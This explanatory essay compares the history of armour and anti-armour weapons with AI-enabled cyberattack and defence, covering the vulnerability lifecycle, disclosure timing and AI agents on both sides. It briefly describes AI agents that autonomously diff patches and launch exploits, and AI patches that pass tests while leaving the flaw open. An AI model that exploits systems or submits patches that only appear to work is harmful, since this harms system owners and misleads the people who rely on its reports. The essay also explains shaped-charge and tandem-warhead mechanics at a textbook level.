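# Armour, anti-armour and AI-enabled cyberattack: does defence catch up, and how long does it take?

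## What is being compared, and what would count as defence catching up?

In both war and computer security, attackers find a new way to do harm, defenders look for an answer, and a good answer usually pushes the attackers to change method again. Tanks and anti-tank weapons are a long and well-documented example. Software security is a more recent one, in which AI systems now find and exploit flaws for attackers and help defenders repair them.

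Tom Wintringham and J.F.C. Fuller, two British writers on war, thought that weapons and protection take turns in the lead. If that is true of armour, and if software behaves at all like armour, then people who now face AI-enabled attacks can expect defence to catch up and might even estimate when. The question for both histories is therefore whether defence catches up after each new form of attack, and how long it takes. Answering it requires first deciding what counts as catching up and which date to count from.

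### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend or risk to succeed, compared with what the defender must spend to prevent it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, trace the term to strategic and military studies, where Glaser and Kaufmann gave it an early formal treatment in 1998. In software, an attacker may need only one serious flaw, while a defender who wants a guarantee has to find and patch them all. But an attack usually takes several steps, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert assessment for governments, treats each step as a chance for the defender to notice. The balance doesn't measure how long defence takes to catch up, because a cheap and effective defence can exist for years before most of the people who need it have it.

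### One flaw, from discovery to the last machine

An invented example helps explain the vocabulary of software security. A small company sells a program that lets office staff download files from a shared folder, and it runs on 10,000 machines. The programmer forgot to make the program check that a requested file is in that folder, so a stranger who sends the right sort of request can fetch any file on the machine, including the list of passwords. That mistake is called a vulnerability, or flaw, because it lets someone do what the software's owner did not intend.

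On 2 March a security researcher notices the flaw and writes a few lines of code that fetch the password file. This code is an exploit, a program or procedure that turns a vulnerability into unauthorised access or damage. The researcher uses it only to prove that the flaw is real, then reports the flaw privately to the company. This is the start of coordinated disclosure. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the company gets a fixed period to develop and release a fix before the public learns the details. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report by the AI company Anthropic on its programme for finding flaws in important software, gives the customary periods as 90 days from discovery or, if a fix comes sooner, about 45 days after the fix. The extra weeks give users time to install it.

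The company releases a patch on 6 April. A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability, and this one is a short check on where the requested file sits. On 23 April the company publishes a description of the flaw. The fix usually comes before the announcement. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found this order in 242 cases, about 78 percent of those it traced, with an average of nearly 17 days between the two events.

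The patch protects only the machines that have it, and anyone can work out the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program to see which lines changed. On 25 April a criminal who has done this starts fetching password files from unpatched machines. The flaw is now an n-day, meaning one that attackers exploit after its disclosure on systems that still lack the patch. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' Impact on N-day Exploits* (2026) attributes a large share of the real-world harm in cybersecurity to n-days. The time to exploit is the number of days from disclosure or patching to the first known exploitation. Here it is two days counted from the announcement and 19 counted from the patch. Published figures are hard to compare because they can start from either date.

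If the criminal had found the flaw in February and used it at once, it would have been a zero-day, and the time to exploit would have been negative. Specialists do not agree on what "zero-day" means. Google's threat analysts, in their review of attacks in 2025, use it for a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. NIST's *zero day attack*, an entry in the US standards institute's glossary, requires instead that the flaw be previously unknown. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, lists three meanings for "zero-day attack" alone: an attack before the vendor knows of the flaw, before the public knows, or before a fix exists. From here on, "zero-day" has Google's meaning, which is the best for measuring intervals because a patch's release has a public date and the moment when a vendor first learned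 of a flaw often does not.

By 6 May half of the 10,000 machines have the patch, so the patch half-life is 30 days. The other half take longer, because some owners test every update before installing it and others have forgotten they run the program. The last machine to get the patch, a clinic's server, gets it the following February. A few hundred others never do. CERT/CC calls a flaw that never gets patched a "forever day" and says one can arise when the vendor has stopped supporting the product, the vendor no longer exists, or the owner decides not to install the fix.

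An owner without a patch can still use a mitigation, a defence that makes a whole class of vulnerabilities harder to exploit without fixing each one. If the file-sharing program runs under an account that can read only the shared folder, the flaw is almost useless to the criminal, as are similar flaws in the program that nobody has found yet.

### What AI agents do on each side

Until recently, the skilled steps in that story needed a skilled person. AI agents, which are AI models that can use tools and carry out a series of steps by themselves, now find flaws, write exploits and write patches. Attackers and defenders use much the same underlying skill. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that finding flaws quickly helps attackers exploit them and equally helps defenders patch them first.

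Defenders have used it at scale. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partner organisations had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in roughly a month with one model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model also writes exploits. One uses a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, and would let an attacker forge the certificates that a bank's website uses to prove it is genuine. The library now has a patch.

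Attackers have moved quickly too. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that cyberattacks still involved people, because AI systems lost track of long sequences of steps and failed to recover from simple errors. By November Google had found an attackers' system that does the job of the criminal in the invented case. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that the system compares a program's code before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it without human involvement. Even the private period before disclosure may now protect less than it did. Anil Madhavapeddy argues, as summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), that in open-source projects, whose code is public, agents can build a working exploit from the publicly visible clues developers leave while they prepare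 a fix.

AI is so far worse at repairing flaws than at finding them. Google sells a defensive agent, CodeMender, which checks whether a suspected flaw is real by building and running exploits in an isolated test environment (Poireault, 2026, *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*). Writing a good patch is harder than confirming that one is needed. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models of mid-2026 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw and changed nothing else the program did. Few patches passed, and many blocked some routes but left others open. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, describes a related failure, in which the AI's patch stops the program from crashing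 but leaves the underlying mistake, and the usual tests don't detect it. Anthropic says the hard part of software security used to be finding flaws and is now verifying, disclosing and patching them, which still takes a great deal of human work.

Who gets a capability first also matters. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before any general release to give them a head start, a period when defenders can use an AI capability that attackers do not yet have. Anthropic expected other companies to build equally capable models soon. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. Once such a model can do the same work, an attacker can use it offline, where the developer cannot monitor it.

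### Three meanings of catching up

A lag is the time from the first effective use of a new form of attack until defence reaches a given stage in countering it. The stage must be specified because "caught up" can mean any of three stages. The first answer is when a working counter exists, adoption is when an army issues it or a company releases it, and general use is when most of those at risk have it and use it well.

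Suppose an army breaks through a fortified line in May 1930 with a new kind of armoured vehicle. The defenders soon find that an ordinary field gun, aimed straight at the vehicle, will stop it. Field guns are heavy and scarce, so the defenders design a light gun for the purpose, and then have to manufacture thousands and train the crews.

| Stage | Event in the invented case | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
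| First effective use of the attack | The vehicles break the line | May 1930 | – |
| First answer | Field guns stop the vehicles in battle | August 1930 | 3 months |
| Adoption | The army issues a purpose-built gun | May 1933 | 3 years |
| General use | Most front-line battalions have the gun and trained crews | May 1938 | 8 years |

One historian could say that defence caught up within a season and another that it took most of a decade, and both would be right about the same episode. An average that mixed the two kinds of figure would be worthless. The last row is also hard to interpret, because if the attacker introduces a vehicle with thicker armour in 1936, the gun reaches general use two years after it stopped being good enough. The defenders have then caught up with an obsolete threat. A lag therefore means little unless it is compared with the time the attacker needs to produce the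 next form of attack.

In software, the stages can be far apart. In 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry spread by itself through hundreds of thousands of Windows computers, encrypted their files and demanded payment. Murphy and Stone put the losses at more than $4 billion. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier, so the lag to adoption, counted from the attack, was minus two months. The patch was still not in general use when the damage began. The starting date is also disputable. The US National Security Agency had known of the exploit for years and may have used it. If it did, the flaw's first effective use came long before WannaCry, and the lag to a first answer was years. First use is harder to date for an exploit than for a breakthrough of a fortified line, because a spy agency can use an exploit without its victims ever learning of it.

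The condition that defenders use the counter well is needed because they can adopt it and still leave gaps, as Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, did. The developers of Apache Struts, a software component on which Equifax relied, announced a flaw on 6 March 2017. Equifax's staff began patching immediately and believed they had finished within days, but they had missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May and had taken records on about 148 million Americans by the time Equifax shut it down on 30 July.

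"Most of those at risk" is a deliberately modest threshold, because forever days mean that some machines will never get the patch. CERT/CC's guide to coordinated disclosure similarly aims to shrink the number of vulnerable installations as fast as possible. Even a modest threshold can be slow to reach. Murphy and Stone cite a British government finding that only 32 percent of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. They distinguish "leading-edge" organisations, which have the money and staff to change their defences quickly, from "trailing-edge" ones, which run old software and treat security as one priority among many. Leading-edge organisations can be safe long before trailing-edge ones, so the date when large technology companies adopt a defence is a poor guide to when most organisations will have it.

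The same three stages apply to tanks and to software, though the evidence for them differs. For an anti-tank gun, the evidence is the first battle in which it worked, the order that brought it into service and the records of how many units had it. For a patch, it is a fix that really removes the flaw, the release date and surveys of the machines at risk. Software also needs two separate measures of time, one for a single flaw and one for a whole class of flaws. A patch fixes a single flaw, but the same kind of attack, such as tricking a program into handing over files from outside its folder, can recur in thousands of other programs. Countering that kind of attack takes a mitigation or a different way of writing software. The tank was a new kind of attack in this broader sense, so the time taken to counter it is most comparable to the time taken to counter a whole class of software flaws.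 A patch that arrives within a week is weak evidence of how long that will take.

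## What did Wintringham and Fuller claim about armour and weapons?

The idea that weapons and protection take turns in the lead comes from Tom Wintringham and Fuller. Wintringham (1898–1949) served in the First World War as a mechanic and despatch rider with the Royal Flying Corps, became the British Communist Party's military expert, and commanded the British Battalion of the International Brigades in the Spanish Civil War. He left the party in 1938. In July 1940, when Britain expected a German invasion, he opened a training school in London for the Home Guard, the country's part-time defence force, where veterans of the Spanish war taught volunteers how to fight tanks. His *Weapons and Tactics* came out in 1943. J.N. Blashford-Snell, a British army officer, revised it for a new edition in 1973.

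J.F.C. Fuller (1878–1966) joined the staff of the new British Tank Corps, helped plan the battle of Cambrai in 1917 and then wrote "Plan 1919", a proposal for a large tank offensive to end the deadlock of the trenches (Smith 1999, *J.F.C. Fuller*). He retired as a major general in 1933 and became involved with the British Fascist movement. His *Armament and History* (1945, reissued 1998) argues that weapons have decided more battles than skill, leadership, strategy or numbers. Neither man was neutral, since Wintringham had trained people to stop tanks and Fuller had spent much of his career promoting them.

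### Wintringham's six periods

Wintringham held that armies win through mobility, hitting-power and protection, according to a summary by the Israeli brigadier general Yair Nafshi in *Thoughts on the Future Ground Battlefield and the Modern Weapons Systems* (1984). Surprise, skilful manoeuvre and concentration at the decisive place have also won battles, but Wintringham thought these nearly always came from superiority in one or more of those three qualities. He considered it foolish to ask which of the three qualities mattered most, because the answer had changed from one age to another.

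Wintringham found the pattern in military history easier to see if he started with protection. The dominant force was armoured men on foot two thousand years ago, armoured men on horses a thousand years ago, and armoured vehicles in his own day. Between these armoured periods, in which protected fighters or vehicles dominate the battlefield, came unarmoured ones. Mobility is a poor starting point because armies did not simply get faster. Cavalry dominated in some ages and hardly mattered in others, for reasons that had to do with hitting-power and protection.

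| Period | Dates | Length | Who or what dominated | Battle at its end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unarmoured | Prehistory to 479 BC | – | Fighters mostly without armour, since people knew little about working metal | Plataea: armoured Greeks drive the Persians out of Europe |
| First armoured | 479 BC to AD 378 | 856 years | Armoured foot soldiers | Adrianople: Goths destroy a Roman army |
| Second unarmoured | 378 to 774 | 396 years | Cavalry, usually light, relying on missiles more than on close combat | Pavia: Charlemagne's victory brings armour back |
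| Second armoured | 774 to 1346 | 572 years | Armoured knights | Crécy: English longbowmen defeat French knights |
| Third unarmoured | 1346 to 1917 | 571 years | Firepower, which grew enormously with modern industry | Cambrai: the tank gets its first real chance |
| Third armoured | 1917 to ? | Open | Tanks and other armoured vehicles | – |

The two completed armoured periods ended differently. After Adrianople the advantage passed to horsemen who could move faster than the legions, while at Crécy it passed to a harder-hitting weapon that had developed within the armoured armies. Wintringham noted that knights had used archers as helpers for centuries, and that the archers' value rose gradually until England's Plantagenet kings found that archers with the Welsh longbow could beat knights.

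The boundaries are less firm than the dates suggest. Charles Oman's *The Art of War in the Middle Ages A.D. 378-1515*, an essay first published in 1885, also begins at Adrianople, but it traces a single "rise, supremacy, and decline of heavy cavalry" from there to the battle of Marignano in 1515. Wintringham starts the age of the armoured horseman almost four centuries later and ends it 169 years earlier, at Crécy. The answer to the armoured horseman therefore took 572 years on Wintringham's dates and 1,137 on Oman's. Some of the difference may be because the two men were dating different stages. Crécy was a victory for one army that had adopted the longbow, whereas by Marignano ways of beating heavy cavalry had spread across much of Europe.

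Cambrai raises a similar difficulty. Colin Gray, a British strategist who distrusted explanations of war that rest on machines, thought the tanks of 1918 "useful, but no more than that". *Weapons for Strategic Effect* (Gray, 2001) mainly credits better artillery and newly skilled infantry, working together, with breaking the deadlock. If that is right, massed tanks were first used effectively at Cambrai in 1917 but did not dominate until some years later.

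### Fuller's constant tactical factor

Fuller broke fighting down into almost the same parts. According to Coroalles (1988), in *Lectures on FSR III Revisited*, he started from a duel between two unarmed men, who each have to move, hit and guard themselves. An army does the same things through movement, weapons and protection, and Fuller added a fourth element, the people who control them. He ranked weapons far above the rest, believing that the right ones made up 99 percent of victory. In 1920 he claimed that no army would have "a dog's chance" against the army of fifty years later. Napoleon was a much greater general than Lord Raglan, the British commander in the Crimean War, yet Fuller thought Raglan would have beaten him in 1855 because Raglan's men had better rifles. He also thought Moltke's Prussians would have crushed Raglan eleven years after the battle of Inkerman because they had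 the needle gun, a rifle loaded from the rear.

An army with inferior weapons loses so much that it has every reason to find an answer, and Fuller thought that armies always did. His "constant tactical factor" is the claim that every improvement in weapons is eventually met by a counter-improvement. Coroalles, who takes the claim from Fuller's *Machine Warfare*, adds that the counter cancels the original advantage and can be new tactics, better protection, more firepower or greater mobility. By 1918 both sides had an answer to the machine guns and rapid-firing artillery that had stopped infantry attacks on the Western Front. The British and French had built tanks, and the Germans had changed their tactics, sending dispersed infantry to infiltrate enemy positions.

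The claim is more plausible, but also harder to refute, because it allows so many kinds of answer and sets no deadline. "In time" could mean a season or six centuries, so Fuller's defenders can say of any unanswered weapon that the answer has not come yet. The constant tactical factor therefore gives a reason to expect a counter but no way to estimate when it will come.

Nuclear weapons are hard to reconcile with the constant tactical factor, which would lead one to expect a counter that made them ineffective. Nobody had found one when Fuller wrote in 1961 that physical warfare in its nuclear form had "eliminated itself". Smith reports that he thought using the weapons would mean mutual suicide. States were holding one another back by owning the same weapon.

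### The dominant weapon

Fuller also tried to define which weapon matters most at any given time. He called this the dominant weapon, the one that "on account of its superior range, can be brought into action first" (quoted by Nafshi), so that the other weapons can be used under its cover. It need not be the most powerful or accurate weapon, and Fuller explained in a 1942 article that it need not win the battle itself. The sarissa, a pike 18 to 21 feet long, let Alexander the Great's infantry hold an enemy in place while his heavy cavalry charged. The English longbow killed and wounded the French knights' horses, which let the English knights charge home. In Wintringham's account the longbow ended the age of armoured knights, whereas in Fuller's it helped armoured knights to win.

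The tank does not fit the definition well, because artillery and aircraft can strike from further away. Fuller still called it the "master weapon" of land warfare, arguing that its speed set the pace for everything else on the battlefield. Judging weapons by pace can give a different result from judging them by range.

This matters because Fuller hoped, in the 1920s, that a scientific method of studying war would let soldiers predict future events from past ones. He was right in one important case. *Lectures on FSR III* (1932) described a war of fast mechanised forces, and the Soviet army eventually raised its printing to 100,000 copies, while readers in England had bought only 500 by 1935. When Coroalles applied Fuller's method in 1988, he concluded that the helicopter would be the next master weapon and that ground armour would come to a halt as completely as infantry had in the First World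 War. Three years later, American armoured divisions advanced rapidly against Iraq. Coroalles had been writing about war with a first-rate opponent, so the Iraqi campaign did not disprove his forecast. But the method left the choice of weapon to his judgement and did not predict when the change would come.

### What drives the change, how fast it runs and whether it ends

Fuller also divided history into ages, which he named after valour, chivalry, gunpowder, steam, oil and atomic energy. His ages do not recur, whereas Wintringham's armour returns in different forms, on foot, on horseback and on tracks. Wintringham attributed the change between periods to the shifting balance between mobility, hitting-power and protection, and a new weapon begins a new period only if it makes armour dominant or ends its dominance. Fuller thought the main cause of change was human inventiveness, with each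 side's inventions prompting the other's. This cycle of improvement and counter-improvement could repeat many times within a single age.

They also disagreed about how fast warfare changes. Wintringham's completed periods with a known beginning lasted between 396 and 856 years, and the last two were almost equal in length. He proposed no general rule that periods get shorter. Fuller thought the rate of change had risen throughout history, so much that commanders should treat change as a condition of war, like terrain, time and supply. The expectation that counters will come faster as technology advances follows Fuller's view and has little support in Wintringham's dates.

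Wintringham marked the end of the third armoured period with a question mark. The pattern implied that another unarmoured period would follow, and some later commentators dated its start to the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. Fuller expected no final winner. He believed that people could restrict war but never eliminate it, so the search for better weapons and better defences against them would also continue.

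Critics have found Fuller's emphasis on weapons either too obvious or too strong. Kirkus Reviews thought *Armament and History* said little more than that weapons continue to influence history. Gray agreed with part of the constant tactical factor, since he thought technological leads were usually brief and new technology was bound to provoke a competitive response, but he rejected Fuller's claim that weapons make up 99 percent of victory. By Gray's account, the French and British had slightly more and slightly better equipment than the Germans in 1940, but lost to an army that used its equipment far more skilfully. In the Pacific in 1942, Japan had the better military aircraft, and American pilots compensated by learning new ways to fight in the air.

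Gray also gives an example of armies finding an answer and then losing it. By 1918 they had learned how to use artillery together with other arms. Most of the major powers let those skills lapse between the wars because they expected so much from tanks and aircraft, and the British regained central control of their artillery only by 1944. Fuller's claim that a counter will come does not account for an army that has the right guns when the next war begins but has lost the skill to use them effectively.

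### The shorter cycle of tank and anti-tank weapon

Wintringham's scheme has only one turning point in the twentieth century, at Cambrai in 1917. The later contest between tanks and anti-tank weapons, from the first anti-tank rifles to guided missiles, falls within his third armoured period for as long as that period lasts. In the Second World War, designers answered each increase in anti-tank power with thicker armour and more speed. Coroalles remarks that the German Panzer I of 1938 and the Panther of 1944 had little in common except that both moved on tracks. That change took six years, compared with the 571 years between Crécy and Cambrai.

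The quick alternation of tank and anti-tank weapon is therefore a different cycle from Wintringham's periods, and Fuller's constant tactical factor describes it better. A gun that stops the enemy's current tank may stop only that model, and both armies can go on building their forces around tanks. An armoured period in Wintringham's sense ends only when a weapon or method stops armour from dominating the battlefield and improved armour fails to restore its lead. In software terms, the gun resembles a patch, and the weapon or method that ends a period resembles a mitigation.

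For this reason, a long list of successful anti-tank weapons isn't evidence against Wintringham, and the lengths of his periods don't show how quickly an army can produce such a weapon.

### Protection is not the same as defence

Protection is the ability to avoid or withstand a blow, while defence is the role of the side trying to prevent an attacker from succeeding. The tank's armour mainly served attackers, since it let them cross ground that machine-gun fire had closed to men on foot. The guns that stopped tanks were hitting-power in Wintringham's terms, and they often served defenders. An armoured period is therefore not the same as a period in which defence has the upper hand. The defensive deadlock of 1914–17 belongs to Wintringham's third *unarmoured* period, even though trenches protected millions of soldiers, because his label refers only to armour that fighters take with them.

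Fuller's terms make it easier to distinguish the two. He separated direct protection, such as armour or a trench, which reduces the effect of a hit, from indirect protection, which keeps the enemy from landing one. Fast movement and weapons that make the enemy take cover both give indirect protection. He also made it a rule that when two weapons differ in range, the longer-ranged one protects while the shorter-ranged one attacks. Coroalles gives the example of anti-tank missile crews who support an attack by protecting their own side's tanks as they advance.

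Coroalles concludes that more firepower tends to help the defender and more mobility tends to help the attacker, while the effect of more protection depends on who has it and what they are trying to do. When a designer thickens a tank's armour to defeat a new anti-tank gun, protection has caught up with hitting-power, and the attacker has gained. So in the history of the tank, defence catches up when anti-armour weapons and methods can stop an armoured attack.

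In armoured warfare, the attacker usually has the armour and the defender has the gun that pierces it. Software reverses this arrangement, because the attacker has the weapon, an exploit, and the defender has the protection, a patch. The two histories should therefore be compared by how well the defender stops an attack, whether with a gun or a patch.

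## How long did it take to answer the tank, and then to answer anti-tank weapons?

The contest between armour and anti-armour weapons began on 15 September 1916, when the British army first sent tanks into battle, near Flers on the Somme. Accounts differ on how many took part. *An introduction to some of the Anti-Tank Weapons in the collection*, from the Ditsong National Museum of Military History, reports that 49 tanks crossed no man's land while German rifle and machine-gun bullets bounced off them. According to the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapons Lethality* (1964), a volume of papers from a study for the US Army, 49 set out but only 36 reached the starting line. Those 36 had local success, though most broke down, got stuck or were knocked out by enemy fire.

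### Field guns, rifles and the first anti-tank guns, 1916–1918

Bullets had failed, but artillery worked at once, so the lag to a first answer was less than a day. Weapons and Warfare's *Tank Shock 1916* (2015) notes that from the beginning an ordinary field gun with ordinary shells could knock out a tank at two miles. German soldiers had feared worse, having heard rumours of armoured "land cruisers" that nothing less than a six-inch shell could stop, according to another article in Weapons and Warfare. Seven months before Flers, Colonel Ernest Swinton, one of the tank's early British advocates, had warned in draft instructions for its use that artillery and mines were the main dangers.

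German infantry could also fight tanks themselves with steel-cored K bullets, which were fired from ordinary rifles and machine guns and could pierce the armour of the earliest tanks. Arnold Blumberg writes for Warfare History Network that front-line troops learned, without any general directive from the high command, to place machine guns with K bullets in pairs, one group behind another. By March 1917 the British had steel plates that K bullets could not pierce, and the Mark IV tank went into battle with better armour that June.

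Much of the German defence still relied on old or borrowed equipment. According to the website *First World War Anti-tank Measures*, a 50 mm gun made in 1891 and mounted in a small metal turret near Ypres probably knocked out several British tanks on 31 July 1917. At Cambrai that November, about 300 British tanks reached the starting line. More than half of those that attacked were out of action within 12 hours, but in two days the offensive advanced six miles into German-held territory, the deepest advance of its kind since 1914. The Germans then counterattacked, retook most of the ground and captured more than a hundred tanks. Field guns that they had mounted on trucks to shoot at aircraft were particularly useful against tanks.

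Weapons designed specifically to stop tanks came later. Mauser began producing a 13 mm anti-tank rifle in January 1918, 16 months after Flers. It was in effect a giant infantry rifle, weighing about 16 kg, and soldiers disliked its recoil. In July 1918 the German high command asked for designs for a light anti-tank gun, and Rheinmetall had delivered about 600 guns by the end of the war. Some accounts put an earlier Rheinmetall gun at the front in early 1917, which would shorten the lag before adoption to roughly half a year.

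General use of anti-tank defences is harder to date. A Weapons and Warfare article on the German defences of 1918 describes troops damming streams, casting concrete obstacles and digging in field guns near the front line. It suggests that the Germans could have beaten a large tank offensive that year if their own spring offensive had not worn out their army. By that reckoning, anti-tank defence was close to general use within two years of Flers. It weakened the artillery, because guns reserved for use against tanks could not do their normal work, and losses among them were heavy.

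The British also prepared defences, although they faced few German-built tanks. Germany completed only 20 tanks of its own design during the war, against more than 6,000 built by the Allies, according to 1914-1918-online's *Tanks and Tank Warfare*. The Western Front Association's *Anti-Tank Weapons in the First World War* describes British instructions of February 1918 that told field guns and machine guns to fire at the infantry accompanying enemy tanks. A tank without infantry could not easily see or fight off men who crept up on it with grenades. Separating tanks from infantry became a lasting anti-tank tactic, and the standard response was to keep them together. The British also gave their Tank Corps a squadron of aircraft for close support at Amiens in August 1918. Swinton had recommended this two years earlier to help tanks against enemy guns.

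### Twenty years of preparation and the defeat of 1940

Rheinmetall began designing a 37 mm anti-tank gun in 1924 and produced the first in 1928. By the late 1930s most European armies had guns of about that size, which could pierce most of the tanks in service in 1939. If equipment is the only measure, the answer to the tank had reached general use about 20 years after Flers.

Germany, however, had changed how it used tanks. It formed its first three panzer divisions on 15 October 1935, each combining tanks with motorised infantry, artillery, engineers and an anti-tank battalion. Radio let commanders move the tanks together, and dive-bombers partly replaced artillery that could not keep up. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization attributes Germany's lead partly to its defeat in 1918. The peace treaty had banned it from owning tanks, so it had no old ones to fit its tactics around.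 The victors had thousands, with a top speed of four to eight miles an hour, and little money to replace them. They still saw the tank as support for infantry on foot. In the United States a law reserved tanks for the infantry, so the cavalry had to call its own tanks "combat cars".

Poland fell to these methods in September 1939. In May 1940 German armoured divisions crossed the Meuse at Sedan and reached the Channel a week later. French anti-tank guns could damage German tanks, but the French had spread the guns along a long front, while the Germans concentrated their tanks at a few points. In early June the new French commander, Maxime Weygand, instead had his troops hold villages and woods as strongpoints, with guns facing in every direction, and keep firing after the tanks had gone past. German losses rose sharply for several days. The method was sound, but the French had too few reserves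 to close the gaps, and the line broke.

The Red Army developed the same idea with far more guns, mines and time. It organised specialist anti-tank artillery regiments in 1942. At Kursk in July 1943 it let German armour attack through several belts of minefields and mutually supporting anti-tank positions, and the offensive failed within two weeks. Kursk came almost four years after the invasion of Poland. In a reply to a reader below The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare*, Shawn Woodford estimates that the German advantage lasted "perhaps two years". His estimate is shorter because it ends when Germany's opponents began to fight in a similar way, whereas by Kursk they could do so on a vast scale.

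Thicker armour caused a separate problem for anti-tank guns. At Arras in May 1940, German 37 mm shells bounced off British Matilda tanks, and the Germans stopped the attack with field artillery and 88 mm anti-aircraft guns. They had the same problem with T-34 and KV tanks when they invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and again used the 88 mm guns. A proper replacement, a 75 mm anti-tank gun, first reached the troops in November 1941 and had become the main German anti-tank gun by 1943. Five months from invasion to first delivery was very quick for a new gun, and was possible only because German firms had begun designing it before the invasion.

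### How a shaped charge gets through armour

A conventional anti-tank shell has to hit very hard, which requires a long, heavy gun. The shaped charge removed the need for such a gun and let one or two soldiers carry a weapon that could destroy a tank.

The warhead contains a block of explosive with a cone-shaped hollow at the front, and a thin layer of metal, usually copper, lines the hollow. When the explosive detonates, it crushes the cone inwards and squeezes part of the metal into a narrow jet, whose tip can travel at eight kilometres a second or more. At that speed the pressure on the armour is so far above the strength of steel that both metals behave almost like liquids. The jet pushes the armour aside and uses itself up as it goes. In the simplest theory,

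depth of penetration = length of jet × √(density of jet ÷ density of armour).

Copper is a little denser than steel, so an ideal copper jet 40 cm long would pierce about 43 cm of steel. The explosive in the warhead supplies the jet's energy, so a slow rocket does as much damage as a fast one if the warhead detonates at the right distance and the jet stays straight and unbroken. Most later protection works by interfering with the jet.

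American troops took the first bazookas, shoulder-fired rocket launchers with shaped-charge warheads, to North Africa in November 1942. The British PIAT and the German Panzerfaust followed in 1943. All three had a short range, and the first Panzerfausts reached only about 30 metres. The quickest answer was therefore to keep enemy infantry at a distance by surrounding the tank with friendly infantry and firing machine guns at likely hiding places. Crews also hung sandbags, spare track and wire mesh on their tanks, with doubtful results. The Germans introduced thin side plates on their tanks in 1943 mainly to stop Soviet anti-tank rifles, although the plates often appear in lists of defences against shaped charges.

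An effective change to the armour itself took much longer. Composite armour combines steel with materials such as ceramics or glass fibre, which resist or disturb the jet better than the same weight of steel. The Soviet T-64, which went into production in the mid-1960s, was the first tank with composite armour to be built in large numbers. Britain revealed its own version, Chobham armour, in 1976, and new Western tanks had composite armour from about 1980. Composite armour was thus adopted more than 20 years after the bazooka appeared, and came into general use among the leading armies after about 40.

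### Guided missiles and the October 1973 war

Shaped charges became more dangerous when soldiers could steer them from a distance. John T. Burke, a retired US Army colonel, traced how long this took in a paper in *Workshop on Asymmetries in Exploiting Technology as Related to the U.S.-Soviet Competition* (deLeon and Digby, 1976), published for the US defence department. The basic technology was available by 1945, in a German air-to-air missile. France fielded the first anti-tank version, the SS-10, in the mid-1950s. The United States worked on its own missile, the DART, from 1952 to 1958, then cancelled it because it was unreliable, at a cost of about $40 million. Burke dates the Soviet Sagger to about 1965, though others put it in service two years earlier.

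Burke thought that American developers had treated tanks and anti-tank weapons as separate subjects. They worked hard to improve tank armour and guns while their anti-tank weapons lagged, although by the early 1950s cheap missiles were already likely to beat thicker armour. He also found a gap in short-range anti-tank weapons, which had been evident in both the Korean and Vietnam wars. He did not accept that American soldiers had merely used their rocket launchers badly.

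The Sagger became famous after 6 October 1973, when Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal with Saggers and RPG-7s, hand-held launchers that also fire shaped charges. Israeli armoured units counterattacked over the next two days, often with little infantry or artillery, and lost many tanks. After their easy victory in 1967, the Israelis had come to rely on tanks and aircraft and had neglected the other arms.

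The Sagger had a weakness that soldiers could exploit without new equipment. Its operator had to watch the missile and steer it by wire with a joystick throughout its flight. At the maximum range of three kilometres, that took about 25 seconds. Israeli crews learned to watch for the launch, warn one another by radio, move unpredictably and fire at the operator's likely position. Artillery and mortars forced operators to take cover, and infantry advanced with the tanks to clear them out. On 14 October Egyptian tanks attacked and suffered a heavy defeat, and the following night Israeli forces began to cross the canal.

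The Israelis' first answer to the missiles, combining tanks with infantry and artillery, took about a week. This method was already familiar in 1918, so they were partly recovering an old skill. How much damage the missiles did is disputed, because tank guns and RPGs also destroyed many Israeli tanks. The starting date is also open to argument, because Israel had used French SS-10 missiles in 1956 and North Vietnamese troops had fired Saggers in 1972. October 1973 is the usual choice because missiles first affected the course of a large tank battle then.

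### Reactive armour, tandem warheads and active protection

Reactive armour breaks up the jet before it reaches the main armour. It consists of flat boxes, each with a layer of explosive between two metal plates, which crews bolt to the outside of the tank at an angle to the likely line of attack. An incoming jet sets off the explosive, which drives the plates apart. As the plates move across its path, the jet has to keep cutting through fresh metal, which bends and fragments it. The remaining fragments usually can't get through the main armour. Israeli tanks first carried reactive armour into a major war in Lebanon in June 1982, almost nine years after the shock of the 1973 war. The Soviet army was fitting its own version by the mid-1980s, and thousands of its tanks had it by the late 1980s.

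Missile designers replied with tandem warheads, which contain two shaped charges, one behind the other. The small front charge sets off the reactive armour. The main charge fires a fraction of a millisecond later, once the plates have moved out of the way, and sends its jet through the gap. The American TOW 2A missile, which entered service in 1987, used this arrangement, and a tandem rocket for the RPG-7 followed about a year later. Adoption took about five years, helped by the fact that a tandem warhead could fit into an existing missile and use the same launcher, so armies had less to buy and learn.

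Active protection is designed to stop a missile before it hits the tank. "Soft-kill" systems hide the tank with smoke or confuse the missile's guidance. "Hard-kill" systems detect an incoming round by radar, calculate its path, and fire a small charge or a spray of fragments to destroy or damage it near the tank. This can happen before either charge of a tandem warhead detonates, so the timing that lets these warheads defeat reactive armour gives no advantage.

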